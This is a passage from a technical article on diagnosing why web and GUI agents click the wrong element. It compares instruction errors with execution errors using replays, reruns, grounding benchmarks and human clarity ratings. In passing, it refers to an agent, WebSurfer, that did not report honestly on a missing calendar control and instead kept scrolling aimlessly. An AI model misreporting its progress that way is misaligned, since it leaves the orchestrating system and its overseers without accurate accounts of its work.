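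The log cannot show whether an honest report at step 55 would have saved the calendar run. The Orchestrator might have moved on sooner and found the page, or it might have hit the same content filter after fewer steps. Ma and colleagues' method is to edit the suspect step and rerun the system from there.

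## Testing the diagnosis by running the step again

A log records only one attempt at a click, and the same executing agent might act differently on a second attempt because language models often give different outputs for the same input. The logs of a failed click can look very similar whether the agent misreads a clear instruction one time in ten or an ambiguous instruction misleads it nine times in ten. Repeating the step shows how often the click goes wrong, and repeating it with changes shows which ones fix it.

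### What one failed run rules out

A version of this problem comes up when agents test web applications. If an agent can't complete a test, the application may be broken or the agent may have made a mistake. *DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the application as a graph whose nodes are interface states and whose links are actions. The application passes a test if at least one path reaches the required state, so a failed run rules out only the path it followed.

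In one example, an agent had to upvote a post in a particular forum. It failed on the homepage, then started over and failed again along almost the same path. On the third attempt, it looked for parts of the interface it had not yet reached and found the upvote button, and the vote count rose from 1500 to 1501.

Hong and colleagues ask whether the agent or the software was at fault. They don't compare instruction errors with execution errors, so applying their argument to that distinction is an inference. Part of the argument applies easily, because a wrong click is also just one of the outcomes that an instruction could have produced. Their treatment of successes doesn't apply. A successful run proves that the software works because it shows that a path to the goal exists, but a correct click doesn't prove that the instruction was sound, because the agent may have guessed.

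### Four tests from the same starting point

To test the failure on the settings page, a developer restores the page to its state just before the click, with the half-edited address in the form and the subscription still active. The developer gives the executing agent the same context and standing rules as before, and can then run four tests.

1. *Same words, same agent.* This measures how often the original failure recurs.
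2. *New words, same agent.* The new instruction has to mean the same element. "Click the Cancel button under the address form" could replace "click Cancel", but an instruction to reload the page could not, because that would change the plan.
3. *Same words, another agent.* A different model receives the original instruction, the context and the same view of the page.
4. *Same words, shown to people.* Each person marks every element that fits the instruction.

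The people in the fourth test serve as the reference reader, so their answers give *T* directly. The other tests measure what agents do with the words, so they give indirect evidence about the instruction. An agent succeeds in those tests if its click lands on the intended target *t*, whatever happens later in the task.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, offers a tool with operations that closely match the first three tests. It can redraw the agent's decision at a chosen step, edit the history the agent sees, or swap the model, and it then runs the agent forward many times. Shah scores the outcome of the whole run. Because the agent also makes all its later decisions again, even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter, since rerunning it gives a later mistake another chance not to happen. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a fresh decision still clearly changes the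 outcome. Scoring the click itself avoids this problem, provided that the developer knows *t*.

| Same words, same agent | New words, same agent | Same words, another agent | People | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds | Agree on *t* | A one-off execution error, or a passing fault in the page |
| Usually fails | Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds | Agree on *t* | Execution error that recurs with this wording |
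| Usually fails | Usually fails | Usually succeeds | Agree on *t* | Execution error that rewording does not cure |
| Fails or varies | Usually succeeds | Fails or varies | Split, or agree on another element | Specification error |
| Clicks something else | Usually succeeds | Reports that nothing matches | Find no match | Joint failure, if the first agent had orders to report |
| Usually fails | Usually fails | Usually fails | Split | Probably a joint failure |
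| Usually fails | Usually fails | Usually fails | Agree on *t* | The page, or a weakness that both agents share |

Testing only the original agent can't distinguish the second row from the fourth, because in both the agent fails with the old wording and succeeds with the new. The people's answers do distinguish them, so the fourth test is worth running early, especially as it needs only the saved screen.

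The third test needs similar caution, because another agent may succeed with "click Cancel" only because it prefers buttons with the shortest label, and that button happens to be the right one on this page. If the people disagree about which of the two buttons to click, the instruction was still ambiguous.

Joint failures can mislead a developer who stops after one test. With "click Cancel in the pop-up", correcting either the instruction or the agent's response to it prevents the wrong click, so each correction, tried alone, seems to reveal the whole cause. Shah describes the same problem for failures that require two bad steps. When each step is tested while the other stays bad, the effects add up to about twice the true total. Shah divides the blame with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every combination of the other steps. In a synthetic run that failed only if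 two steps both went wrong, those steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received about zero.

Other joint failures need both corrections. Suppose an agent told to "click Cancel" clicks "Save". A clearer instruction may not help if the agent reads the page badly, and a better agent may still choose the wrong Cancel button if the page has more than one. Giving the clearer instruction to the better agent tests for this. If the step succeeds only with both changes, the instruction and the execution both needed repair.

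### Why a successful rewording proves little

A correct click after rewording doesn't prove that the old wording was at fault, because a weak executing agent can fail on a clear instruction and extra words can help it. *Plover* (2026), which studies people steering agents that use graphical interfaces, reports seven perception errors and five grounding failures among 26 cases. In these, the agent chose the wrong element although the intent was correct. The repairs included guidance in ordinary language and annotations on the screen.

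A constructed example shows how little a successful rewording may tell the developer. Suppose that, before any rerun, a specification error and an execution error are equally likely. Suppose too that reruns are independent once the cause is fixed, with these chances of success:

| Test | If the instruction was at fault | If the execution was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Old wording, run again | 0.2 | 0.7 |
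| New wording | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The old wording does well in the right-hand column because the original failure was mostly bad luck. If the developer tries only the new wording and it succeeds, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a specification error as

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.53.

The success has moved belief from 50% to 53%. The new wording was likely to work in either case, so its success says little about the cause. If the developer instead runs the old wording again and it fails, the probability becomes

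0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

After the old wording failed on its first rerun, the probability of a specification error was 73%. A successful run with new wording then raises it only to 75%. A second failed rerun of the old wording would have been more useful, raising it to 88%. If the first rerun had succeeded, the probability would have fallen to 22%.

The example depends on the chosen numbers, but the need to rerun the old wording is general. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds this control into a benchmark for models that diagnose failed runs. The diagnosing model picks a step and one replacement action. The benchmark then restores the state before that step, performs an action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus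 the success rate with the original action.

The control removed 16 of 78 failures that had seemed consistent. Canale and Soulis began with failed runs on tasks that the agent had also failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. They continued each run five times from an early point with the original action, and kept the 62 runs in which at most one continuation succeeded. The other 16 succeeded at least twice with no repair. The rate varies between datasets, and they cite another in which unguided reruns repaired only 6.90% of failures.

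For an instruction, the corresponding score is the success rate with the new wording minus the success rate with the old. In the constructed example, it would be about 0.6 if the instruction was at fault and about zero if the execution was. A large difference could still mean either that the instruction was unclear or that the agent persistently misreads a sentence that people find clear.

### Editing the instruction and replaying the run

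Ma and colleagues' DoVer (short for "do-then-verify") applies reruns to systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs others. A language model first divides a failed run into *trials*, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carry it out. For each trial, a model proposes which agent and step went wrong, and another prompt turns that hypothesis into an edit to either the orchestrator's plan or its message to a sub-agent. DoVer then restores the run to that step, inserts the edit and lets the system continue. It does this three times for each edit.

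Ma and colleagues count a hypothesis as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns complete the task. They count it as partly confirmed if the task usually still fails but, in at least two reruns, the agents follow the edited instruction and make clear progress, measured against milestones from a human solution. If the agents follow the edited instruction but make little or no progress, they count the hypothesis as refuted. Everything else is inconclusive, most often because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction.

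| Tasks | Edited trials | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, further easy tasks | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |
| GSMPlus (school mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

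The first three sets all used Magentic-One, while the mathematics problems used a different agent framework. On those three sets, DoVer turned 18–28% of failed trials into successes and confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the hypotheses. For comparison, Ma and colleagues tried two methods that criticise the final answer and then revise it or let the system run for one more round. Neither repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When, probably because by the end of a long run the system had moved too far from the original mistake.

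They also found that several different edits could each repair the same run, which complicates the idea of a single decisive error. Since Who&When's labels are also uncertain, they judge a diagnosis by whether the edit helps. That standard is sensible for repair but less useful for determining fault. If a clearer instruction at step 12 and a new plan at step 40 would each have saved a run, success with either doesn't show whether the original mistake was in the instruction or the plan.

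DoVer edits only the orchestrator's side, which is a more serious limit for separating instruction errors from execution errors. When a sub-agent has failed, DoVer prompts a model to work out how the sub-agent should have acted and to rewrite the orchestrator's instruction to produce that behaviour. It therefore rewrites the instruction even when the error was in execution. If the rerun succeeds, DoVer has found a useful workaround, but the original instruction may have been clear.

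One confirmed case comes from the same task as the calendar run. According to the diagnosis, WebSurfer kept scrolling aimlessly through an archive despite explicit guidance. DoVer edited the instruction to request a search of the archive for entries from 1–7 August 2015 that mentioned certain keywords, and the system found the right answer. The edit changed the search method as well as the wording, and the diagnosis it confirmed was partly about WebSurfer's conduct. Testing whether an honest report about the missing year control would have saved the calendar run would require replacing WebSurfer's message with such a report and letting the Orchestrator continue.

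The inconclusive cases are more informative about execution. In one, the edited instruction told WebSurfer to go straight to the bottom of an article. The instruction was clear enough, but WebSurfer scrolled down only one page because it had no tool for jumping to the end. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer's edits solved three cases that had been inconclusive. This is close to the third test, except that the agent was upgraded rather than replaced.

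Ma and colleagues also don't report how often the same runs recovered when restarted from the same steps with the original message unchanged, so some of the 18–28% may have recovered without the edit. The prompt used to write the edits also includes the task's correct answer and an instruction not to reveal it. An edit could still steer the system towards that answer, which an outer agent wouldn't have in normal use.

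### Choosing a rerun that could settle the question

DiagEval uses the failed run to decide what to try next. A model reads a summary of the run and picks a restart point and a likely source of error. The agent may have missed its target, failed to see part of the interface or reasoned badly, or the page may have been unstable. The system then proposes five probes and runs up to three of them. Each probe is one of three types:

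- *Type A* tries another way to reach the same goal, for example a keyboard shortcut in place of a click.
- *Type B* looks for something hidden, by scrolling, opening menus or visiting other pages.
- *Type C* repeats the action under nearly the same conditions, to see whether the failure is stable.

If any probe succeeds, the software passes and the failure is attributed to the agent. Each failed probe raises a score for a software defect, which starts at 0.5. In one example, where a file-upload button did not respond, a failed type B probe raised the score to 0.67, then a failed type C probe raised it to 0.83 and a failed type A probe to 0.89. A failed type A probe adds the least because an agent that missed the button once could easily miss it again in a new way. Hong and colleagues set the weight of each probe type by hand after checking 41 pilot cases, and they don't treat the score as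 a calibrated probability.

DiagEval recovered 45.6–62.1% of false negatives, meaning working software that an agent had marked as broken. Baselines that retried without such probes recovered 17.5–46.2%. On the benchmark WebDevJudge-Unit, which had 114 false negatives, the fairest comparison is with a baseline that makes three fresh attempts and counts any success. That baseline recovered 28.9%, while one round of DiagEval, with up to three probes, recovered 45.6%. A second round raised this to 59.6%.

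The advantage was smaller on the other benchmark, RealDevBench. Two plain reruns recovered 46.2% of its 132 false negatives and one round of DiagEval recovered 47.0%, a difference of one case. The plain reruns cost about $0.06 per case and the diagnosis about $0.18. After a second round, DiagEval had recovered 62.1%.

More attempts also create more chances to pass broken software. After two rounds, DiagEval had wrongly cleared 26 of the 186 real defects that the agent had initially caught on WebDevJudge-Unit, and 11 of 73 on RealDevBench. Overall accuracy still improved on both benchmarks, by 8.4 points to 78.3% on WebDevJudge-Unit and by 16.6 points to 81.6% on RealDevBench.

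The probe types are useful for diagnosing a delegated click, although none was designed to test an instruction. Type C is close to the first of the four tests. Type B would help with "click Cancel in the pop-up", because it could show whether the pop-up didn't exist or was just out of view. Type A is harder to interpret because it usually changes both the agent's method and the directions it follows. A success therefore rules out the software as the cause, but either the instruction or the execution could still be at fault.

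### Reruns that repeat the same mistake

The constructed example assumed independent reruns, but an agent may misread a page the same way every time. On WebDevJudge-Unit, a majority vote over three attempts recovered only 14.0% of the false negatives, while a single retry recovered 17.5%. Voting keeps the wrong verdict if most attempts at a case fail.

Suppose instead that half of the execution errors in the example are persistent, and that after one of these the old wording succeeds on only 20% of reruns, the same rate as when the instruction is at fault. One failed rerun then raises the probability of a specification error from 50% to 59%, rather than to 73%. More failures by the same agent can't raise it above 67%, because a persistent misreading produces the same results as a bad instruction. Trying another agent helps more. If an agent without the same weakness also fails with the old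 wording, the probability rises from 59% to 80%.

The failed attempt can cause the repetition if it stays in the agent's context. In one of Hong and colleagues' cases, a dashboard showed six tasks but the list below it showed four. Runs that resumed from the failed attempt kept counting the rows in the list. A fresh attempt used the status filters instead and found one task not started, three in progress and two completed, for a total of six. In the first of the four tests, the agent should therefore get only the context it had before the original click.

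Two models can also fail for the same reason if they use the same software to read the screen and click. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it studied to tools that passed on screen evidence that was non-existent, stale or not tied to the live target. It also describes a desktop agent in which one part of the program rounds a coordinate of 2.5 up to 3, while another rounds it to the nearest even number, 2. Near the edge of a button, an error like that would recur whatever the wording or model. This is why the last row of the table includes weaknesses that both agents share. Before blaming the page, a developer should try an agent that uses different tools for reading and clicking, or have a person click the button.

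### When the page cannot go back

All the tests except the one with people work only if someone can restore the page. If the wrong click cancelled a real subscription, reloading the settings page won't bring the "Cancel subscription" button back. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and demonstrates the method with mock tools. *CausalFlow* (2026), another method for testing repairs, reruns code and arithmetic tasks, but for browsing tasks it uses a language model to predict whether the repaired run would have succeeded. The prediction may be useful, but it is another interpretation of the log, so it can't independently check the first one.

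Even a page that seems restored may differ in ways that matter. Hong and colleagues replay the earlier steps or navigate back to the same screen, and they warn that hidden session data and delayed effects can be hard to reproduce. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) measured such differences in a test environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one five times and ran a fixed sequence of actions without a language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

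The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every restored run matched the original. Comparing restored copies with one another would never have exposed the problem, so they recommend comparing an unedited restored run with the live one. They note that DoVer reports no such measurement. The final grade never changed in their experiment, so it is unknown whether such differences would mislead a diagnosis.

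Canale and Soulis use a stricter check that suits a simulated environment. Before any intervention, their benchmark repeats all the earlier actions and confirms that every observation matches the record exactly. A live website with advertisements and changing timestamps would rarely pass. For a test of one click, it may be enough to confirm that the same candidate elements are in the same places before the agent acts.

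Cost limits the number of reruns. Two rounds of DiagEval roughly doubled the average cost of evaluating a case, from $0.07 to $0.15 on one benchmark and from $0.11 to $0.23 on the other. Adding checkpoints and replay to a second agent framework also took Ma and colleagues about a thousand lines of code and a few days of one engineer's time. A small number of reruns can also give the wrong diagnosis. A developer might run the old wording five times and blame the execution if at least three runs succeed. With the probabilities in the constructed example, the developer would miss a faulty instruction about 6% of the time and wrongly blame a sound one about 16% of the time.

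A developer can still run part of the test when the page is gone. The executing agent chooses an element before it clicks, so the developer can give it the instruction with the saved accessibility tree or screenshot and record its choice without performing the click. This doesn't affect any real account, and each attempt takes one model call. It is enough to compare wordings and agents when the error was a wrong choice of element. It can't reproduce a click that missed its target, an advertisement that moved the page or a button whose script had not loaded, and for those errors the developer has only the original record.

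## Measuring how many wrong clicks are due to wording

Rerunning a failed click can show what caused that one failure. A developer deciding whether to improve the outer agent's instructions or replace the executing agent also needs to know how often each cause occurs.

Grounding benchmarks make this easier to estimate. Each item has a saved screenshot, an instruction and a box around the intended target *t*. The model outputs a point, which counts as correct if it falls inside the box. The screenshot and target are fixed, so a researcher can vary only the instruction given to the same executing agent.

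### Three different shares

In a constructed example, a developer collects 1,000 delegated steps, including the successful ones. People judge 800 of the instructions clear and 200 unclear. The developer runs every step with its original wording, then again with a new wording that people have judged clear.

| Original instruction | Steps | Wrong clicks with the original wording | Wrong clicks with the new wording |
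|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 160 | 112 |
| Unclear | 200 | 120 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 152 |

The new wording reduces wrong clicks by 128, or 46% of the original 280. But 48 of those 128 were execution errors, even though rewording fixed them, because the original instructions were clear enough for people to tell which element to click.

Of the wrong clicks, 120 (43%) followed unclear instructions. Replacing those instructions with clear ones prevented 80 wrong clicks, or 29% of the total. The agent would probably have missed the other 40 anyway, since it still misses that many with clear instructions.

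The share "due to wording" could therefore be 46%, 43% or 29%. The 46% is the predicted overall benefit of better wording, the 43% is how often the outer agent gave a faulty instruction (including joint failures), and the 29% is the benefit of repairing only the faulty instructions. A study can measure only the first of these unless people judge the original wording.

The developer has to rerun the successful steps as well, because a new wording can break a click that used to work.

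### Phi-Ground's 951 failures

Phi-Ground is a family of small Microsoft models that output click coordinates. A larger model describes the target and Phi-Ground then finds it, so the two models act roughly as an outer agent and an executing agent. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-Ground Tech Report*, tested a version with about 4 billion parameters on 1,534 items from ScreenSpot-Pro. This benchmark uses screenshots of professional software, and its targets cover 0.07% of the screen on average.

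With the benchmark's own short instructions, the model got 38% of the items right and failed on 951. The researchers then gave it new descriptions in three stages, each time retrying only the items it still got wrong.

In the first stage, OpenAI's o4-mini used the screenshot and the short instruction to write a longer description of the target's function, position and appearance. In the second stage, o4-mini wrote the description from a screenshot with the correct box already marked, and human experts corrected its mistakes. The third stage repeated the second seven times, with a new description each time.

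| New description | Failures recovered | Share of the 951 | Still failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, written without the answer | 292 | 30.7% | 659 |
| Written with the answer, corrected by people | 236 | 24.8% | 423 |
| Seven more of the second kind | 88 | 9.3% | 335 |

In 117 of the last 335 failures, the target or its surroundings contained text in a language missing from the model's training data, such as Chinese. The other 218 included failures on screens with extreme shapes, regions that are hard to describe in words, and targets such as the blank cell in row 13, column 8 of a table.

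Zhang, Xu and colleagues call the first group of recovered failures "planning omissions" and the second "planning errors". Both names refer to how the planner described the target, not to whether the step was right for the task. The two groups don't match specification errors exactly either. In one example from the first group, the instruction contained the word "keyword", and the model clicked the label with that word instead of the white input box. Most people would know to click the box, so this looks like an execution error that the phrase "white rectangle" happened to fix.

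In an example from the second group, o4-mini said a button was in the upper right, where it usually is in that program. But two pages were open side by side, which had moved the button to the centre. The rewriting introduced a specification error, whether or not the original instruction was clear.

The agent succeeded with at least one new description on 616 of the 951 failed items (65%), but this is neither the share of failures caused by the original wording nor an upper limit on that share. Some of the other 335 items may have had both an ambiguous instruction and an agent that couldn't find the target from any description, and rewording wouldn't reveal these joint failures.

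### Recoveries that need no new words

Each stage also gave the model another attempt, and the researchers did not rerun the original wording as a control. Rerunning it might have recovered quite a lot if the model's outputs were sampled, though nothing if the model always gave the same output for the same input. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that repeated attempts at the same item during training were all correct or all incorrect only about 70% of the time.

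Even an irrelevant change to a page can turn a wrong click into a correct one. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 390 steps from saved web pages. One variant changed the style of the page and shuffled the order of its buttons. Instructions that name the target, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", still described the same element.

The published rates imply that the restyled pages turned about 39% of the failures on these instructions into successes, and a larger number of successes into failures. The models originally failed on only about one in ten of these instructions, so many of the failures were probably borderline, and the recovery rate from restyling might be much lower on ScreenSpot-Pro. Still, a recovery rate of 30.7% is weak evidence about wording until a control measures how many failures would have recovered without a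 change in wording.

Retrying only the failures also hides errors that the new wording causes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report elsewhere that the model scored 51.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro when given o4-mini's longer descriptions for every item. The staged analysis gives 57% because it counts an item as solved if either wording worked. If the two runs are comparable, about 5.5% of the items, or roughly 85, worked with the short instruction but failed with the long one. On that assumption, the net gain from longer descriptions was 13.5 points, which is 22% of the original errors instead of 30.7%.

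The order of the stages also affects the shares. The planner's descriptions came first, so they got the credit for every failure that either kind of description would have repaired. If the descriptions written with the answer had come first, they would probably have recovered most of the same 292 items and left little for the planner's descriptions to recover. Shapley values would remove this effect, but calculating them requires trying every kind of description on every failure.

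A better experiment would rerun all 1,534 items, include the original wording among those tested, and give each wording the same number of attempts. People would also judge whether the original instructions were clear.

### The same description can help one agent and hurt another

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also compared short and long instructions on ScreenSpot-V2, an easier benchmark of phone, desktop and web screens. They tested several grounding models and used o4-mini to write the long descriptions.

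| Model | Accuracy with short instructions | Accuracy with long descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-Ground-4B | 84.1% | 92.3% |
| UGround-7B | 76.1% | 89.0% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| SeeClick | 55.1% | 53.5% |
| OS-Atlas-4B | 71.9% | 57.4% |

Phi-Ground-4B's results alone suggest that the short wording caused about half of the wrong clicks, because the model's error rate fell from 15.9% to 7.7% with the other wording. But OS-Atlas-4B did much better with the short wording. Both models received the same short instructions, so if we judge instructions by a fixed reference reader, they can't be at fault for one model and sound for the other.

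Training probably explains part of the difference. Phi-Ground learned from descriptions of an element's function, position and appearance, which is what the long descriptions contain. The effect also varied by screen type for a single agent. OS-Atlas-4B's score fell from 73.5% to 41.9% on desktop screens but rose from 59.6% to 64.6% on web pages.

An outer agent therefore can't assume that more detailed instructions are safer. Its developer has to test instruction styles on the executing agent that will receive them, and retest them after changing that agent.

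### Clear wordings that lead to different clicks

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGrounder*, measured how much an agent's clicks depend on wording when the wording is clear. They took 564 items from the OSWorld-G-Refine benchmark and had GPT-4o write three new versions of each instruction. Each version had to refer to the same element and be just as specific, but use different words or sentence structure. People then checked the rewrites and corrected any that were ambiguous or changed the meaning.

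This gave four wordings per item, or 2,256 instructions. The check covered only the rewrites, but an original with the same meaning as three unambiguous rewrites is probably unambiguous too. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all random variation between runs.

| Model | Right with the original wording | Right with at least one of four | Right with all four | Gap between any and all |
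|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.3% | 73.4% | 56.0% | 17.4 points |
| BiGrounder-4B | 69.5% | 75.3% | 60.5% | 14.8 points |

For Qwen3-VL-4B, the outcome depended on the wording for about 98 items (17.4%). In one example, from a German-language page about polar ice caps, a differently trained version of the model gave different responses to two requests for the "English" entry. One request placed the entry in the left sidebar's navigation panel, while the other called it an option in the left sidebar. Almost anyone would understand both requests.

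When an agent follows one clear wording of an instruction but fails on another, the failure is an execution error, because the outer agent had no way to know which of several equally good wordings would work. Rewording the instruction is still a reasonable fix, and often the easiest one.

These results also show how a study can overstate the role of wording. Qwen3-VL-4B failed on 34.7% of the original instructions, and at least one rewrite worked for about 23% of those failures. A study that retried only the failures would attribute that 23% to wording. But the rewrites weren't better than the originals. Across all items, 9.3% worked with the original instruction but failed with at least one rewrite, while 8.1% failed with the original but worked with at least one rewrite.

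BiGrounder narrows the gap by changing the agent. Shi and colleagues made it by training Qwen3-VL-4B to describe an element from its coordinates and then find the element again from its own description. Much of the sensitivity to wording remained. In another method, UI-Ins, the executing agent does the rewording itself, which Shi and colleagues describe as an intermediate reasoning step. A successful rewrite then counts as good execution, although an outer agent could have written the same sentence.

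Shi and colleagues also tested both models as executing agents on whole tasks, with GPT-4o writing the instructions for both. Replacing Qwen3-VL-4B with BiGrounder-4B raised the success rate from 40.2% to 42.8% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and from 68.9% to 72.4% on the phone tasks of AndroidWorld. Most failures therefore remained with the new agent. They could come from planning, unclear instructions or weaknesses that both agents share, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

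### Describing a target by its neighbour

The largest effects of wording appear when an instruction doesn't name the target. Wang, Sikka and colleagues gave each step a second, *relational* instruction, which locates the target relative to a nearby element. "Click on the button above 'Email'" might replace "Click on 'Submit' button". The screen, the target and the agent stayed the same.

| Model | Target named | Target described by its neighbour | Drop |
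|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 27.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 41.9 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 56.0 points |

A program generated the relational instructions by finding the nearest interactive element and its direction from the target. If a page has two buttons above "Email", an instruction to click the button above "Email" fits both. People reviewed the items and rejected ambiguous ones, but their criteria (matching text, matching element type and no duplicate targets) seem better suited to instructions that name the target. Some of the drop may therefore come from specification errors.

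Much of the drop is not due to wording, because the same instructions gave very different results with different agents. GTA1 followed 65.8% of them and UI-TARS-1.5 followed 35.0%, so for at least 30.8% of the steps the instruction was good enough for GTA1 but not for UI-TARS-1.5. GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 with further training on clicking. When UI-TARS-1.5 reasoned before clicking, its drop was also smaller, at 48.7 points instead of 63.3, with the same instructions.

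This complicates the obvious repair on the settings page. To follow "click the Cancel button under the address form", the agent has to use the position of the form to choose the right button. The effect may be smaller here because the instruction names the button, unlike the ones in GUI-Perturbed. Even so, the agent can make the same wrong click after a position is added, and the mistake then counts as an execution error instead of a specification error. If the outer agent can see a distinctive label on the target, it would do better to use that label than a position.

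Wang, Sikka and colleagues interpret the drops as failures of spatial reasoning. Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, found a different problem on their own benchmark. The benchmark's 994 items come in pairs that share a screenshot and a reference element but differ in the relation, such as "left of" and "right of", so the correct target switches from one candidate element to the other. If a model misunderstands the relation, it should click the wrong candidate.

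Depending on the type of relation, 60–92% of the models' clicks landed on neither candidate. When a click did land on a candidate, it was the correct one about 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, and nearest and farthest. For whether an element was inside a panel or partly hidden, the models chose little better than chance. So in most failures the models did not locate any plausible element, and a better choice of relation word would not fix that.

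Jahin and Parvez then put a numbered mark on each of the two candidates and asked the model for a number instead of coordinates, so it no longer had to locate them. GPT-5 rose from 30% to 87%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 22% to 57%, OS-Atlas-7B from 10% to 52% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 31% to 40%.

Random guessing between two marks would score 50%, so these gains aren't reliable estimates of how many errors perfect localisation would remove. GPT-5's result shows that it could usually follow the relation once it knew where the candidates were. OS-Atlas-7B's score rose by 42 points, but only to 52%, which is almost no evidence that it could do the same. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below the guessing rate, so the marks may have caused it some other difficulty. Marking every clickable element on the page would be a fairer test, because an outer agent can't narrow the choice to two without already knowing the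 answer.

### Asking people whether an instruction is clear

None of these comparisons can separate unclear instructions from an agent's sensitivity to wording unless someone judges whether the instructions are clear. Jahin and Parvez had five people examine 196 items and say, for each one, whether the instruction was unambiguous on that screenshot and which of two boxes it referred to. Jahin and Parvez dropped the 11 items (5.6%) that fewer than three people called unambiguous.

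The five agreed closely on whether instructions were clear (a kappa of 0.94) and somewhat less on which box was meant (0.79). On the remaining items, people chose the intended target 96.9% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the models' scores because the people chose between two boxes, while the models had to find a point on the whole screen. With only two boxes, the check also can't reveal a third element that fits the instruction, so it doesn't fully determine *T*.

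Zhao, Chen and Wang (2026) used a stricter question in *WinDeskGround*. They generated desktops with several overlapping windows and had three people judge whether each of 100 instructions uniquely and accurately described its target. On average, the raters approved 85% of the instructions. People who know the intended target may find a vague description adequate, so the true share of clear instructions could be lower.

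In the same study, instructions were more often ambiguous on crowded screens. The share of items with several valid targets rose from 4.6% with two to four windows and a fully visible target to 15.4% with ten to fifteen windows and a mostly covered target. More windows meant more buttons that fit the same kind of description.

These rates limit how many wrong clicks ambiguity can explain. If a share *u* of instructions is unclear and the agent fails on a share *e* of all items, then at most *u*/*e* of the failures followed an unclear instruction. On desktops with four to six windows, 7.2% of the items had several valid targets and a model called InfiGUI failed on 38.4%, so ambiguity of this kind could account for at most 19% of its failures. With eight to twelve windows, the limit fell to 15% because the failure rate rose faster than the share of items with several valid targets. If the raters'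 15% rejection rate applied to the desktops with four to six windows, the limit there would be 39%.

Removing the unclear items and rescoring the models gives a more direct estimate. When Jahin and Parvez did this, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose only from 31.1% to 32.4% and GPT-5's from 29.1% to 29.7%, so unclear instructions explain very little of the failure on that benchmark.

Outer agents may write much worse instructions than the ones in these benchmarks, which people or programs wrote for a target they could already see. An outer agent may work from an old screen or a guess about the site, as the Orchestrator did when it asked for a year control that the calendar didn't have. None of these studies had people judge the clarity of instructions that an outer agent wrote in the middle of a task, so the share of its wrong clicks that come after unclear instructions is still unknown.

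When a log has too many instructions for people to check, a model can screen them first. Shi and colleagues compared three automatic checks on 300 generated instructions, 27 of which people had labelled incorrect. Comparing the text with a reference instruction caught only 5 of the 27. That comparison gave a high score to "Click the star to follow the repository" when the target was a star for saving the page. A language model judge caught 20. Testing whether the grounding model could find the target from the instruction caught 25, but it also rejected 13 of the 273 correct instructions.

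Those 13 may just have been sentences this model couldn't follow. The screening model, like any reference reader, should therefore be different from the executing agent. People should also check samples of the instructions the screening model accepts and of those it rejects.

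## What the executing agent should report back

During a task, the outer agent has to choose its next step based on what the executing agent returns, because it can't ask five people whether its instruction was clear. That report may be little more than "success" or "failed".

On the settings page, the executing agent can report success after clicking either Cancel button, so a success flag doesn't show whether it clicked the right one. A report of "failed" is also hard to act on, because the agent may have found two Cancel buttons, no pop-up or an advertisement covering the button, or it may have run out of time. Rewording the instruction helps if two buttons fit it, but not if the pop-up doesn't exist, and a slow page may need only a second attempt.

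### Which fields to include

A field belongs in the report if it could change what the outer agent does next.

| Field | What it helps the outer agent decide |
|---|---|
| Number of elements that fit the instruction | Whether the instruction needs work |
| Element chosen, and why | Whether this is the element it meant |
| Element hit | Whether the click landed where the executing agent aimed |
| Other candidates | What a new instruction has to rule out |
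| Confidence | Whether to check before going on |
| Expected change and observed change | Whether the action had its effect |
| Whether the screen changed between reading and acting | Whether to suspect the page |
| Whether the action can be undone | Whether it can still back out |

The report has to identify the chosen element, for example as "'Cancel subscription' in the plan panel", so that the outer agent can compare it with its intended target. If the element is wrong, the outer agent can also check whether it fits the instruction, which helps to tell instruction errors from execution errors. But the outer agent tends to find its own wording clear, so the report should also include how many elements matched the instruction.

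The report should have a separate field for the element the agent actually clicked, because clicks can miss. *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far wrong clicks fell from their targets. ShowUI-2B, a small model, put 75.9% of its clicks inside the target and another 8.6% within a relative distance of 0.05, so over a third of its wrong clicks were close. The paper's error classification checks distance to the target first, so a click on a neighbouring button can count as a near miss. If that button is "Cancel subscription", its name is more useful to the outer agent than the distance from the target.

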